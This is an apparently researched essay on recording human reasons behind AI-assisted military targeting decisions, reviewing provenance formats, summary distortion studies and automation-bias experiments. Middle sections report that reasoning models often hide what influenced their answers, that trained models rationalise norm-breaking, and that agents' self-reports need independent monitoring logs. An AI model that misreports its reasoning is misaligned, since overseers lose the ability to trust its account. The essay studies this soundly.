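AuditWeave has six types of event: source, retrieval, transformation, inference, decision and attestation. An attestation records that a person reviewed an earlier event and signed it off. It could include the officer's reasons, but a signature alone also counts as an attestation.

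Taufer, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data*, argue that existing provenance schemes record the call to the model or the actions of an AI agent, but not the user's own assessment. Their alternative, the Human–AI Interaction Description Language (HAIDL), stores each exchange between user and AI as one object containing the state of the user's work, the request, the full prompt, the response, the user's feedback, the task and the details of the model.

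A trial in a university data engineering course covered 35 students, four assignments and about 800 recorded exchanges. In 37 cases, a student had access to the AI assistant for an assignment but never used it. The AI log could not show whether these students were doing well or were stuck and not asking for help, but their programming notebooks could, because they recorded which pieces of code had run. A military log has the same limitation, since an officer who never consults the software may be confident or may not know how to use it.

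Taufer and colleagues' claim about other formats is wrong as a general statement, though it is accurate for the three in their table: a standard for monitoring AI models, a provenance scheme for AI agents, and a format for programming exercises that predates AI assistants. A clinical logging format from 2023, which Solozobov reviews, records whether a radiologist signed off on or ignored an AI finding. AuditWeave has its attestations, Solozobov's schema has a field for reasons, and PROV can represent an assessment as an entity like any other. Taufer and colleagues' criticism holds if it means only that provenance schemes seldom *require* the user's assessment.

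HAIDL does not close that gap for decisions either. Its "assessment" is the user's feedback on the AI's answer, or whatever the user did next, and explicit feedback is optional. The officer could rate the summary as helpful and then classify the warehouse for reasons that are not in the object. HAIDL would preserve what she was working on when she queried the AI, which an investigator would want, but the headquarters would still need a separate field for her rationale.

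### Structured arguments, and why people stopped writing them

A free-text box lets the officer write "looks like a depot" and nothing more. In *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, Moghaddam (2026) proposes a stricter format, based on the documents engineers use to argue that a safety-critical system is fit for use. The record is a graph of claims, rules, evidence, assumptions, inferences and uncertainties. A language model drafts the graph from documents it has retrieved. A separate program with fixed rules then accepts the draft or sends it back for repair.

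The central rule is that every claim must link to at least one piece of evidence or be labelled an "assumption", which a person must approve. In the warehouse case, "lorries unload at night" would link to the drone images. "The aid agency no longer uses the building" would link to nothing, so it would have to be labelled an assumption. The headquarters could also require a claim about each building's current civilian use. A draft without one would fail the check, and somebody would have to look for evidence such as the aid agency's list.

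The program checks that a claim is linked to a document but doesn't check whether the document supports the claim. If the model linked "the aid agency no longer uses the building" to the company register, the claim would still satisfy the evidence rule. Moghaddam supports the design with worked examples but has not tested it with users.

In 1970 the planning theorists Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed recording arguments in this form. In their Issue-Based Information System (IBIS), people break a discussion into issues, positions on each issue, and arguments for or against each position. For the warehouse, the issue would be what the building contains, "weapons" and "food" would be positions, and the night deliveries would be an argument for "weapons". In the late 1980s Jeff Conklin and Michael Begeman turned IBIS into a graphical program called gIBIS, and researchers at a Xerox laboratory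 in Cambridge developed a related notation of questions, options and criteria. Engineers called the results *design rationale*, meaning a record of why a product is the way it is.

A software team at the American company NCR kept its design discussions in plain-text IBIS and found design errors when it later transferred the notes to the graphical program. But few organisations kept such records for long. In *Formality Considered Harmful* (1999), Frank Shipman and Catherine Marshall suggested that one reason was that people had to split their thoughts into labelled pieces before they knew what they thought, and often could not say whether a remark was a position or an argument. Jonathan Grudin described another problem in 1988, in a study of why software for groups so often fails. He found that the people who do the extra work are often not the people who benefit from it.

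Both problems would arise at a military headquarters. The officer would spend the extra minutes at 14:35, while a prosecutor, an inspector or next year's trainees would benefit. The approaches that lasted reduced the work of recording reasons. Conklin later had a trained facilitator draw the map during a meeting so that participants only had to talk. Many software teams now write short plain-text notes on the context, the decision and its consequences. On this evidence, three honest sentences from the officer are a more realistic aim than a complete argument graph.

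A language model could also save work by drafting the whole graph from the case file in seconds. But the graph would then contain an argument that the officer approved, which may not be the one that persuaded her. Moghaddam's format reduces this problem by requiring each AI-written node to link to the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents and any human edits. If the officer changed nothing, a reader could at least see that, but couldn't tell whether she had read the draft.

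### The AI's own account of its reasons

A model's explanation of its own recommendation is also weak evidence of how it reached that recommendation. A language model writes an explanation as it writes anything else, by producing text that plausibly follows from what came before. It can do this without access to the calculations that led to its answer, so a fluent explanation may have little to do with them.

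Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. These models are more than a year old and later ones may behave differently, but a headquarters could not assume so without testing its own system.

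Training and instructions also change the reasons a model gives. *Follow the Norm* trained three mid-sized models on examples that either followed or broke fairness norms, then gave them dilemmas such as whether to reveal a secret. After training on the norm-breaking examples, the models tended to justify their choices by self-interest instead of safety. They still sometimes used the language of safety, for example by defending concealment as "setting boundaries". A change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, could suppress these justifications or bring them out. An explanation in the warehouse file would therefore be hard to interpret without the instructions the software was running under.

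In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) propose that an AI agent record what it intends, observes and infers at each step, because they argue that nobody can reliably reconstruct these afterwards. In their example, two runs of a fault-finding agent check the same network component, one because its plan is to test every layer in turn and the other because of a clue in the error message. Both runs leave identical logs of their actions. Recording the intention at the time would distinguish them, but only if the agent's report is accurate, and Vispute and Kadam concede that it may be a rationalisation.

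Their partial solution is to check the agent's actions independently. Separate programs, which the agent cannot alter, log its commands and file changes, and another program compares these logs with the agent's own account. This would catch an agent that reports searching one region when it searched another, but it cannot confirm why the agent searched where it did.

### Which sources shaped the AI's output

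A model's account of its sources is unreliable, so some researchers measure which sources mattered without relying on that account. Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues developed Filtered Decision Logs at Amazon Web Services and describe them in *Visible Reasoning* (2026). The user sees a short rationale beside each AI answer, along with a ranked list of the sources the system consulted and their scores. The user can exclude a source and run the system again.

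The score mainly reflects how closely the wording and meaning of a source match the final answer and the model's intermediate steps. Anbalagan and colleagues stress that this similarity does not show that the source caused the answer. They checked the ranking in three invented scenarios, in which an AI gave advice on a career, an investment and a trip. In each, removing the top source changed the answer more than removing the bottom one. In the career scenario, removing the top source produced an answer with a similarity of 0.72 to the original, compared with 0.91 when the bottom one was removed. These results are encouraging, but three cases with one model and made-up data are not much evidence. In the investment scenario, the four scores ranged only from 0.66 to 0.70, so the order of the sources meant little.

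They also showed the prototype to 50 people, half of them professionals in AI development and half students. After guided sessions with all three scenarios, each participant gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on whether the ranked evidence had helped them understand and trust the recommendation. All 25 professionals and 21 of the 25 students (92% overall) gave a thumbs-up. There was no comparison group without the ranking, and the question combined understanding with trust, although a display can increase trust without improving understanding. The study shows that technically trained people liked the display, but it did not measure whether they made better decisions or spotted more errors.

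In the warehouse case, the aid agency's list would probably score low and sit at the bottom of the ranking, because it does not appear in the summary. That is awkward because Anbalagan and colleagues observed that participants started at the top. The log also describes only the AI's sources. It would capture some of the officer's thinking if she excluded a source and ran the system again, because that would show which report she doubted.

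Citations are a more familiar way of showing sources, and they have a similar weakness. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) distinguishes the sources an answer cites from the sources it is sensitive to. To find the latter, the system removes one document at a time, regenerates the answer and measures how much the text and citations change. An answer based on ten documents needs eleven runs, and the officer's summary would need six.

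Faizan and Alharthi's main example is a question about whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model received ten documents, answered correctly and cited the two right ones, so its answer would have passed an ordinary citation check. But removing one of the cited documents had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited documents changed the output. They suggest that passages about other American film-makers had reinforced the answer.

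The evidence for a gap between cited and influential sources comes from this one example. Faizan and Alharthi ran their system on 7,405 questions but switched off the removal test for that run because of the computation it required. The model was small, with only three billion parameters. The measure is also crude. The average change in the example was 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that removing almost any document rewrote most of the answer, perhaps without altering its substance. A low score doesn't prove that a document is irrelevant either, since the document can affect the model's confidence without changing the wording of the answer.

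The distinction still matters for the warehouse record. If the summary cited the drone images and the informant, the officer might check both and be satisfied. A removal test could show that the phrase "several sources" disappears from the summary without the intercepted phone call. She would then know that the phrase depended on a call in which nobody mentioned weapons.

### Must military AI be explainable?

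Some critics argue that armed forces should not insist on explanations from AI, partly because a true explanation may be impossible. A large model's output results from calculations with billions of numbers, few of which have a meaning that a person could state. The UK Ministry of Defence relies on testing for this reason, and the record formats also allow for this difficulty. For systems based purely on machine learning, Solozobov's schema stores the inputs, model version, output and confidence score, but not how the model got from the inputs to the output.

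Critics also doubt that users need explanations. In *Explainable AI in the Military Domain* (2024), the philosopher Nathan Wood argues that explanations mainly help engineers design and repair a system. Operators gain more from learning to work with it, and an explanation may even harm them by making the system seem more reliable than it is. Armed forces already use detection dogs in a similar way. A handler cannot explain how the dog recognises explosives, but knows from training how often it is right.

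One reply is that the duty to verify applies to each target, and the officer cannot know from a good test result whether the system is right about this building. If it is correct nine times out of ten, it will be wrong about roughly six of sixty buildings, and she will not know which six. Test results may also stop applying when an enemy changes its habits, for instance by moving weapons in food lorries. However, this reply supports explanations only if they are accurate, because a fluent but false one would not help her find the six errors. She would do better to look at the reports herself.

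In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should use models simple enough for people to inspect when making high-stakes decisions, and that these are often as accurate as opaque ones when the data come in well-defined categories. A headquarters could follow that advice for the program that ranks sixty buildings, if the program works from a list of known features, but no comparably simple model can condense five reports into a readable paragraph.

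The critics are largely right about the machine's internal workings, but their argument doesn't apply to the officer's reasons or to the record of what the software received and produced. She can write: "I cannot tell how the system reached its recommendation. I followed it because the system was right about 46 of the last 50 buildings and the drone images fit the recommendation." A superior could check both reasons if the headquarters had recorded what those 50 buildings turned out to contain.

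## Tests of what AI summaries omit or change

Researchers have compared AI summaries of court files, company filings, scientific papers, news stories and product reviews with the originals. Many of the problems they found don't involve false statements, so someone who reads only the summary is unlikely to notice them.

### What a summary can lose

Every summary leaves things out. It hides reasoning when it leaves out something that would have changed how much weight the reader gave to the rest. In the warehouse case this could happen in at least six ways (the wording is invented):

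| Loss | What the reports contain | What the officer reads |
|---|---|---|
| Dissent | An aid agency lists the building as a food store | "Reporting points to weapons storage" |
| Doubt | The informant "thinks" the crates held rockets | "The crates hold rockets" |
| Shared source | The informant heard about the rockets from the man on the phone | "Several sources report weapons" |
| Emphasis | The owner is a seed merchant | "The building has a commercial owner" |
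| Dates | Lorries unloaded on three particular nights | "Lorries unload at night" |
| Link to the passage | Each statement stands in a numbered report | No reference to any report |

The other losses are harder to discover when a summary doesn't link to its sources, because the officer would have to search all five reports to check one sentence. Designers have tried to fix this by adding links from summaries to sources.

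### One source counted twice

The cost of hiding a shared source is easy to calculate. Suppose the officer starts with even odds, so that she thinks the building is as likely to be a depot as not. The drone images, the informant and the phone call each favour "depot" by 3 to 1. That means she would be three times as likely to receive such a report if the building were a depot than if it were not. If the three reports are independent, she can multiply:

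1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, or odds of 27 to 1, which is a probability of 27/28, about 96%.

But if the informant only repeated what the man on the phone had told him, his report adds nothing to the call, and one of the threes drops out:

1 × 3 × 3 = 9, or odds of 9 to 1, which is a probability of 9/10, or 90%.

Suppose the headquarters allows a classification only at 95% or more, or odds of at least 19 to 1. The warehouse would meet that threshold if the three reports were independent, but it does not, because two of them trace back to one man. A summary that described all three reports correctly but omitted this shared source would lead the officer to believe that the evidence met the threshold.

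Real reports often overlap only in part. The informant might have heard the man's story and also seen a crate himself. To raise the odds from 9 to 1 to the required 19 to 1, his own sighting would have to favour "depot" by slightly more than 2 to 1. Nobody at a headquarters has ratios this exact, but counting repeats as separate sources reliably overstates the odds, and the error grows quickly. Ten repetitions of a single 3-to-1 report, counted as ten sources, would give odds of 59,049 to 1.

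Something similar seems to happen in Amazon's AI summaries of product reviews. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that these summaries give too much weight to fake reviews. The software looks for recurring themes, and fake reviews produce more of them because they resemble one another more than genuine reviews do. Zhai and Ching had to rely on indirect signs of honest reviews, such as whether Amazon itself sold the product. In another version of the study, *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, sellers who manipulated reviews received more positive summaries than other sellers, even after adjusting for average ratings. Their sales ranks also improved more than their competitors' after Amazon introduced the summaries. An enemy could benefit in the same way by feeding the same story to three informants.

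### Doubts and qualifications

If a medical abstract reports that a drug helped 60% of the patients in a trial, shortening this to "the drug helps patients" makes the finding broader. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models and checked whether each contained a broad conclusion. They looked for summaries that dropped the quantity ("60% of patients" becomes "patients"), changed a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

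The odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the AI summaries as in the original abstracts. For full medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries with specialists' summaries from the journal service *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds were nearly five times as high for the AI summaries as for the specialists' (odds ratio 4.85), while the specialists' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. This comparison covered only GPT models and DeepSeek. The problem depends on the model, since three Claude models' summaries of abstracts did not differ significantly from the originals.

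Asking for accuracy did not reduce the number of broad conclusions. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries after a plain request and 80 after a request to avoid inaccuracies. Turning the randomness of the output down to its minimum cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether the broader conclusions appeared in the source, not whether they were true. That is the right test for the officer. If the drone images show three nights, "lorries unload at night" may be correct, but she should know that the software made the generalisation and that the nights may be long past.

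Newer evidence that AI removes expressions of doubt is less direct. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine-learning abstracts from before and after language models became widely used. Hedging language, such as "may" or "suggests", fell by 22.8%, while assertive language stayed about the same. This is consistent with AI tools removing hedges without adding assertive language, though writing habits in the field could have changed for other reasons. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and cites a 2025 finding that models tend to favour decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. Intelligence reports rely heavily on words like "probably" and "believes", so a headquarters would benefit from counting them before and after summarising.

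### Dissent

Critics often disagree about films, which makes film reviews convenient for testing whether a summary preserves disagreement. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) uses reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. For about 40% of the films, critics directly contradicted one another on at least one aspect, such as the script. GPT-5 and one mid-sized model could produce reasonable summaries of such reviews, but the same methods gave much worse results with smaller or differently trained models.

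Aghaebe and colleagues therefore used a program to record each critic's view of each aspect and a fixed formula to combine the views, leaving the language model only to put the result into words. This made the results steadier across models. The method would need changes for the warehouse, because the formula selects the compromise that conflicts least with all the critics together. A film can be partly good, but a compromise between "rockets" and "food" is no use to the officer, who needs to see both claims and who made them.

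Every model tested in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) represented minority views less well than the rest when summarising 1,000 opinions at a time. Participants had given their opinions on tariffs and on how AI changes life, and said whether they thought their own view was a minority one. This result may be defensible for an opinion survey, since a short summary has to give more space to what most people think. In target verification, however, one good report of civilians in a building can matter more than four reports of lorries.

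Prompt instructions may help. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), which studies conflicting accounts of history, found that ordinary summarising prompts encouraged models to resolve the conflict and present a consensus that did not exist. Prompts to preserve the conflict scored considerably higher on neutrality. A headquarters could try this with little effort by requiring a separate paragraph on the evidence against the recommendation. It should test the instruction first, because asking for accuracy made the science summaries worse.

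### Emphasis

A summary can also keep the facts and change their tone. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. Overall, 21.86% of summaries had a different label from their source, a share the researchers call *framing change*.

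Those models, which included GPT-3.5-turbo, are now mainly of historical interest. The final version of the study, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), covered five model families and reported a figure of 26.42%. The added models did worse on news interviews than the original four. Qwen3-4B changed the framing of 45.9% of the interviews and Gemma-3-27B changed 41.9%, compared with 22% to 26% for the older models, according to figures that Alessa and colleagues gave their peer reviewers. Both are fairly small models that anyone can download, so the result is weak evidence about the largest commercial systems. However, a headquarters that wants to run software on its own closed network may well choose such a model.

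The measure is crude. One reviewer objected that the method gives each text a single label, even though many texts mix praise and criticism. A few words can also move an interview across the border between neutral and negative, and most of the changes in the interviews were between those two classes. The figures show that tone often shifts, but they don't show that a quarter of summaries would mislead anyone.

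Pastorino and Moosavi (2026), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, used a broader idea of framing. They asked whether a summary presents an event through a particular interpretation, for instance by assigning blame or choosing loaded words. In one example, a human summary stated that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages, while an AI system wrote of a "growing scandal" over meat products. Both could be compatible with the facts.

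Pastorino and Moosavi examined 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, generated by 27 systems. Three AI models voted on whether each summary was framed, and human experts labelled 320 of the summaries as a check. The experts agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" verdicts and found framing in 16.3% of the summaries judged "not framed". Pastorino and Moosavi used these rates to correct the totals.

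Human writers also framed events, in about 53% of summaries of political news and 31% of those on health and science. Larger systems such as GPT-4 and Claude often exceeded both rates. These systems are now old, and summarizing an article in one sentence forces a writer to choose an angle. The study is still useful because it has a human baseline, which the framing figures of Alessa and colleagues lack. If a headquarters replaced its analysts' summaries with AI ones, the summaries would still frame events, possibly more than before.

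A fixed adjustment could not correct for these changes in tone, because their direction varies. In the first study by Alessa and colleagues, the most common change in summaries of product reviews was from positive to neutral. But *Soft Deception by Design*, a presentation on the website of the US Federal Trade Commission, found that AI summaries of hotel reviews were more positive than the reviews themselves. The difference was largest for poorly rated hotels and for hotels with few reviews. If the same held for intelligence summaries, their tone would be least reliable when they were based on the least evidence.

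### Long files and human summaries

Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026), in *Gavel*, had 12 models summarise 100 American civil rights cases, most of them filed in 2025. They compared the results with legal experts' summaries, using a 26-item checklist that included the filing date, the parties and any settlement. The best model was Gemini 2.5 Pro. About two thirds of the checklist information in its summaries matched the experts' (precision 66.6), and it captured a little over half of what the experts had included (recall 55.3).

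Dou and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to omit than to invent. The precision figure is stronger evidence for this than it first appears, because even true information counts against a model if an expert left it out. All the models did well on simple items such as the filing date but struggled with rarer ones such as settlements, even though a settlement can be the most important event in a lawsuit. The aid agency's list is also an unusual item that appears once and could decide the case.

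Gemini's score also fell by about 10% between the shortest files and the longest, which were 16 times as long. When a model instead searched the documents piece by piece for each checklist item, recall was on average 28 points higher than in the top models' summaries. A headquarters could put "evidence of civilian use" on such a list. But this method can find only what is on the list, and 78% of the experts' summaries contained facts that the 26 items did not cover.

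People also omit things when they summarize, but recent evidence suggests that careful writers do better than models. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models, using material that ranged from novels to European legislation. Raters who did not know who had written each summary ranked the human one above any given model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness, although they were shorter relative to their sources. GPT and Claude scored higher for coherence.

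These gaps are modest, and newer models may have narrowed them. The human summaries also came from people who had time to write well; in the court study, each expert summary took one to four hours. An analyst who has ten minutes for five reports may omit more than the software, but Liu and colleagues did not test this possibility.

Their result on coherence means that readers cannot take smooth writing as a sign that a text is complete. Style in general gives readers little help. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), participants could not reliably tell whether a research abstract was written by a person, edited by a language model or generated by one. Overall, 45% preferred the edited version, compared with 27% to 28% for each of the others.

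### From the summary to the decision

Apart from the Amazon sales ranks, all of these results concern texts. They show that a summary differs from its sources, but most differences may not matter. To learn whether they do, researchers have to compare the decisions of people who read the summary with those of people who read the originals.

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether summaries change the judgements AI models make. GPT-5.4-mini condensed 300 sections from the quarterly filings of large American companies to about 4% of their length. Two other models then read either the original or the summary and judged whether the company's prospects looked good, bad or neutral. Because models do not always give the same answer twice, the researchers also had them reread the originals. The judgement changed in 31.5% of cases when the models read the summary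 instead of the original, compared with 7.0% when they reread the original.

Missing context explains part of the difference. Lee and colleagues split the filings into single facts and classified them. Facts that put a headline result into context, such as caveats and comparisons, made up 25% of the originals but only 9% of the summaries. When the researchers restored the missing context to summaries that had changed the judgement, the original judgement returned in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of random or routine facts restored it in only 16% to 19%. Because the number of added facts was the same, this is good evidence that the missing context caused some of the changed judgements.

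Telling the model to keep each point together with its caveats reduced the share of judgements that changed from 31.5% to 21.2%. The share fell to 19.5% when two models wrote summaries and an AI agent chose between them after checking their disagreements against the source, but this was still almost three times the rate for rereading. Lee and colleagues allowed the agent only to choose because letting it edit the summaries had made the results worse in early trials. Summaries from different models also shifted judgements in different directions, which is a reason to record the exact model used for each summary.

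The study has two important limitations. Investment judgements have no agreed right answer, so a changed judgement is not necessarily worse. Also, an AI decider can only work with the text it receives, whereas the officer may know the town, distrust the phrase "several sources" and open the reports.

Alessa and colleagues added an experiment with human readers to the final version of their study. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them, and said whether they would buy the product. Those who read summaries said yes in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The university and the paper both report this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points.

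The researchers deliberately chose examples with extreme changes of framing, such as from negative to positive. In the first version of the study, only 1% to 2% of product summaries changed from negative to positive. The experiment shows that a badly distorted summary can sway people, but not how often ordinary summaries do. Saying that one would buy a headlamp is also a much easier decision than classifying a building.

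Work closer to defence has so far had a different aim. *LLM Forensic Evaluation* (Nias, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models gave advice, not how well they condensed a set of reports. People rated 240 AI answers to prompts from maritime and military-adjacent settings, for instance on whether an approaching object was a ship. The answers scored between 3.4 and 4.2 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and usefulness for action, but only 2.43 for making their sources, assumptions or reasoning visible. The raters agreed poorly, especially about that last quality, so the exact score means little.

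A test that answered the headquarters' question would use old cases where someone later established what the building contained. Some officers would receive the reports, others the AI summary, and a third group an analyst's summary, all with the same few minutes. The equal time matters because an officer with eleven cases waiting may not read five reports carefully, and a flawed summary could still serve her better than a hurried look at the originals. Britain's Home Office has come closer to such working conditions by piloting AI summaries with asylum caseworkers. Researchers could also ask each officer for her reasons, to see whether she mentioned the aid agency's list and how often officers left it out because they never learned it existed.

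## Experiments on whether people follow AI advice and know that it moved them

The officer in the warehouse case opened the system's recommendation at 14:28 and approved it at 14:32. Nobody can repeat her decision without the recommendation to see whether she would have decided differently, but researchers can make a similar comparison between groups. They give some people advice from an AI system, give others the same advice from a human or no advice, and compare the decisions. They can also ask participants for their reasons and check whether anyone mentions the factor that changed the decisions.

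### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Legal scholars often assume that soldiers will defer to an AI system that recommends targets. Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler tested this assumption in *Black Box Warfare* (2026, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*). According to the abstract, quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In their plan for the project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they had left open whether participants would defer to the AI because it seemed objective or avoid it because of its limits and the unclear responsibility for its mistakes.

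*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The gap was especially clear when expected collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property) was high, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky notes that this is a single study with clear limitations, but he is right that it is better evidence than an assumption many authors have repeated without testing.

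However, a comparison of approval rates can't show whether people examine the advice carefully enough. Suppose that soldiers approve 80 of 100 strikes proposed by analysts and 70 of 100 proposed by an AI system, but only 50 in each hundred are justified. These soldiers show algorithm aversion because they approve fewer of the AI's proposals, but they still approve at least 20 unjustified ones. The Israeli result therefore doesn't settle how to interpret press reports that operators in Gaza approved some targets in about 20 seconds. Approvals that fast would be worrying even if the same operators had treated human proposals the same way.

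The effect of the extra information is just as hard to judge. It may have helped participants tell good proposals from bad ones, which would justify their greater trust, or it may only have made the AI seem more thorough, leading them to approve more strikes for no good reason. The abstract reports "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's recommendations, which favours the first explanation, but a firmer test would need cases where the researchers know which strikes were justified.

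### Cadets, the public and a task with a right answer

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults to identify aircraft, with 1,000 participants each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. This task is simpler than approving a strike, but it has a right answer. Participants used the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft with a limit of seven or ten seconds and parts of the picture obscured.

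In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to trust it most, because beginners in many fields overestimate what they understand. As expected, people with the least AI background were slightly averse to the algorithm, those with a little more leaned towards automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. But the people with the most background were not necessarily experts. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the survey's questions about AI correctly, and the background score gave more weight to whether people had used or heard about AI than to these answers. The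 survey is therefore much more informative about beginners than about experts.

*What is Human in Judgment?* repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were at most 25 years old and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to settle the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the comparison group did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). Those percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers' statistical model estimated rates of about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the comparison group.

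The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and infers that aversion was much more common than automation bias. This is doubtful. The cadets did five easy rounds each, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice, or roughly 519 trials in all. The paper counts 516, so it seems to include even those in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. The AI was right in about half of them, or 258, and the paper classifies 229 of those as rejections. But the cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so they must often have had the right answer already when the AI confirmed it. The paper apparently counts keeping that answer as aversion.

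The difference in automation bias is more solid, though its cause is unclear. The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more careful. Yet the cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for AI background, and neither that background nor stated trust in AI predicted who followed wrong advice. The cadets' greater skill at the task may be part of the explanation. The public got only 52% of the practice aircraft right, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for this too, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. Timing may also have played a part, since the public took part in 2022 and the cadets three years later, after chatbots had become common.

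The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, but it made little difference to them whether the adviser was human or AI. (The paper gives higher switching rates in a table than in its text, but in both the cadets switched much less often than the public.) The public hardly reacted to the description of the testing. The cadets' reaction was sensible, but it did not help them in this experiment because the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other. If a headquarters publishes test results for its software, those results need to be accurate because officers may rely on them.

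### Labels on a gunner's screen

In the Australian Army's simulations, the AI had no measurable effect. For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers to play a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team from a distance. Each officer watched 12 short films in which a stranger approached the team. The officers clicked a mouse to shoot, and their orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. The stranger carried a rifle or a camera in one series of films, and a gun or a phone in the other. Some films had correct or incorrect labels like those object-recognition software produces, and others had no labels.

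The first 54 participants showed no effect from the labels, and the researchers wondered whether the films were too clear. They darkened and blurred the footage for the remaining 27, but the labels still made no significant difference to whether people chose correctly.

The participants did need help. The camera had an unusual shape, and many of them fired at the person holding it. For a stranger in uniform with a wrong label on the screen, the researchers estimate from their model that participants chose correctly 94% of the time when he carried a rifle but only 32% when he carried the camera. The report suggests elsewhere that participants hesitated to shoot, but these estimates suggest that they leaned towards shooting. Correct labels could have prevented many of the mistaken shots, but there is no sign that they did.

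With so few participants, the experiment could also have missed a real effect. For the blurred rifle-and-camera films, the model's estimated rate of correct choices was 87% with a wrong label and 70% without one. This difference is not statistically significant, and it would be strange if wrong labels helped people. But the experiment cannot rule out an effect that large, so it cannot establish that labels have no influence.

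Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, offer two explanations. The researchers had told participants that the labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. People also tend to trust their own eyes more than second-hand information. If the second explanation is right, the result applies poorly to the warehouse. The gunner could check a label by looking at the stranger, but the officer has never seen inside the building. To check the summary, she has to read five reports, which are also second-hand.

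### Evidence from civilian work

Professionals sometimes follow wrong AI advice even when they can see the evidence themselves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast X-rays, with suggestions that they said came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made some of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists were correct about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

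These radiologists could see the image themselves, just as the Australian trainees could see the film. But assessing an X-ray is a matter of degree, and a colleague's different opinion is a reason to look again, so it may be easier to persuade oneself that an X-ray belongs in a slightly different category than that a camera is a rifle. The suggestions were also right most of the time, so the radiologists had reason to trust them. Military intelligence also involves judgments of degree and, when the software works well, suggestions that are usually right.

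*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. The experiments found no evidence that people follow an algorithm's prediction more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. Like the Israeli study, they compared two sources of advice, so they don't show whether people follow both too readily.

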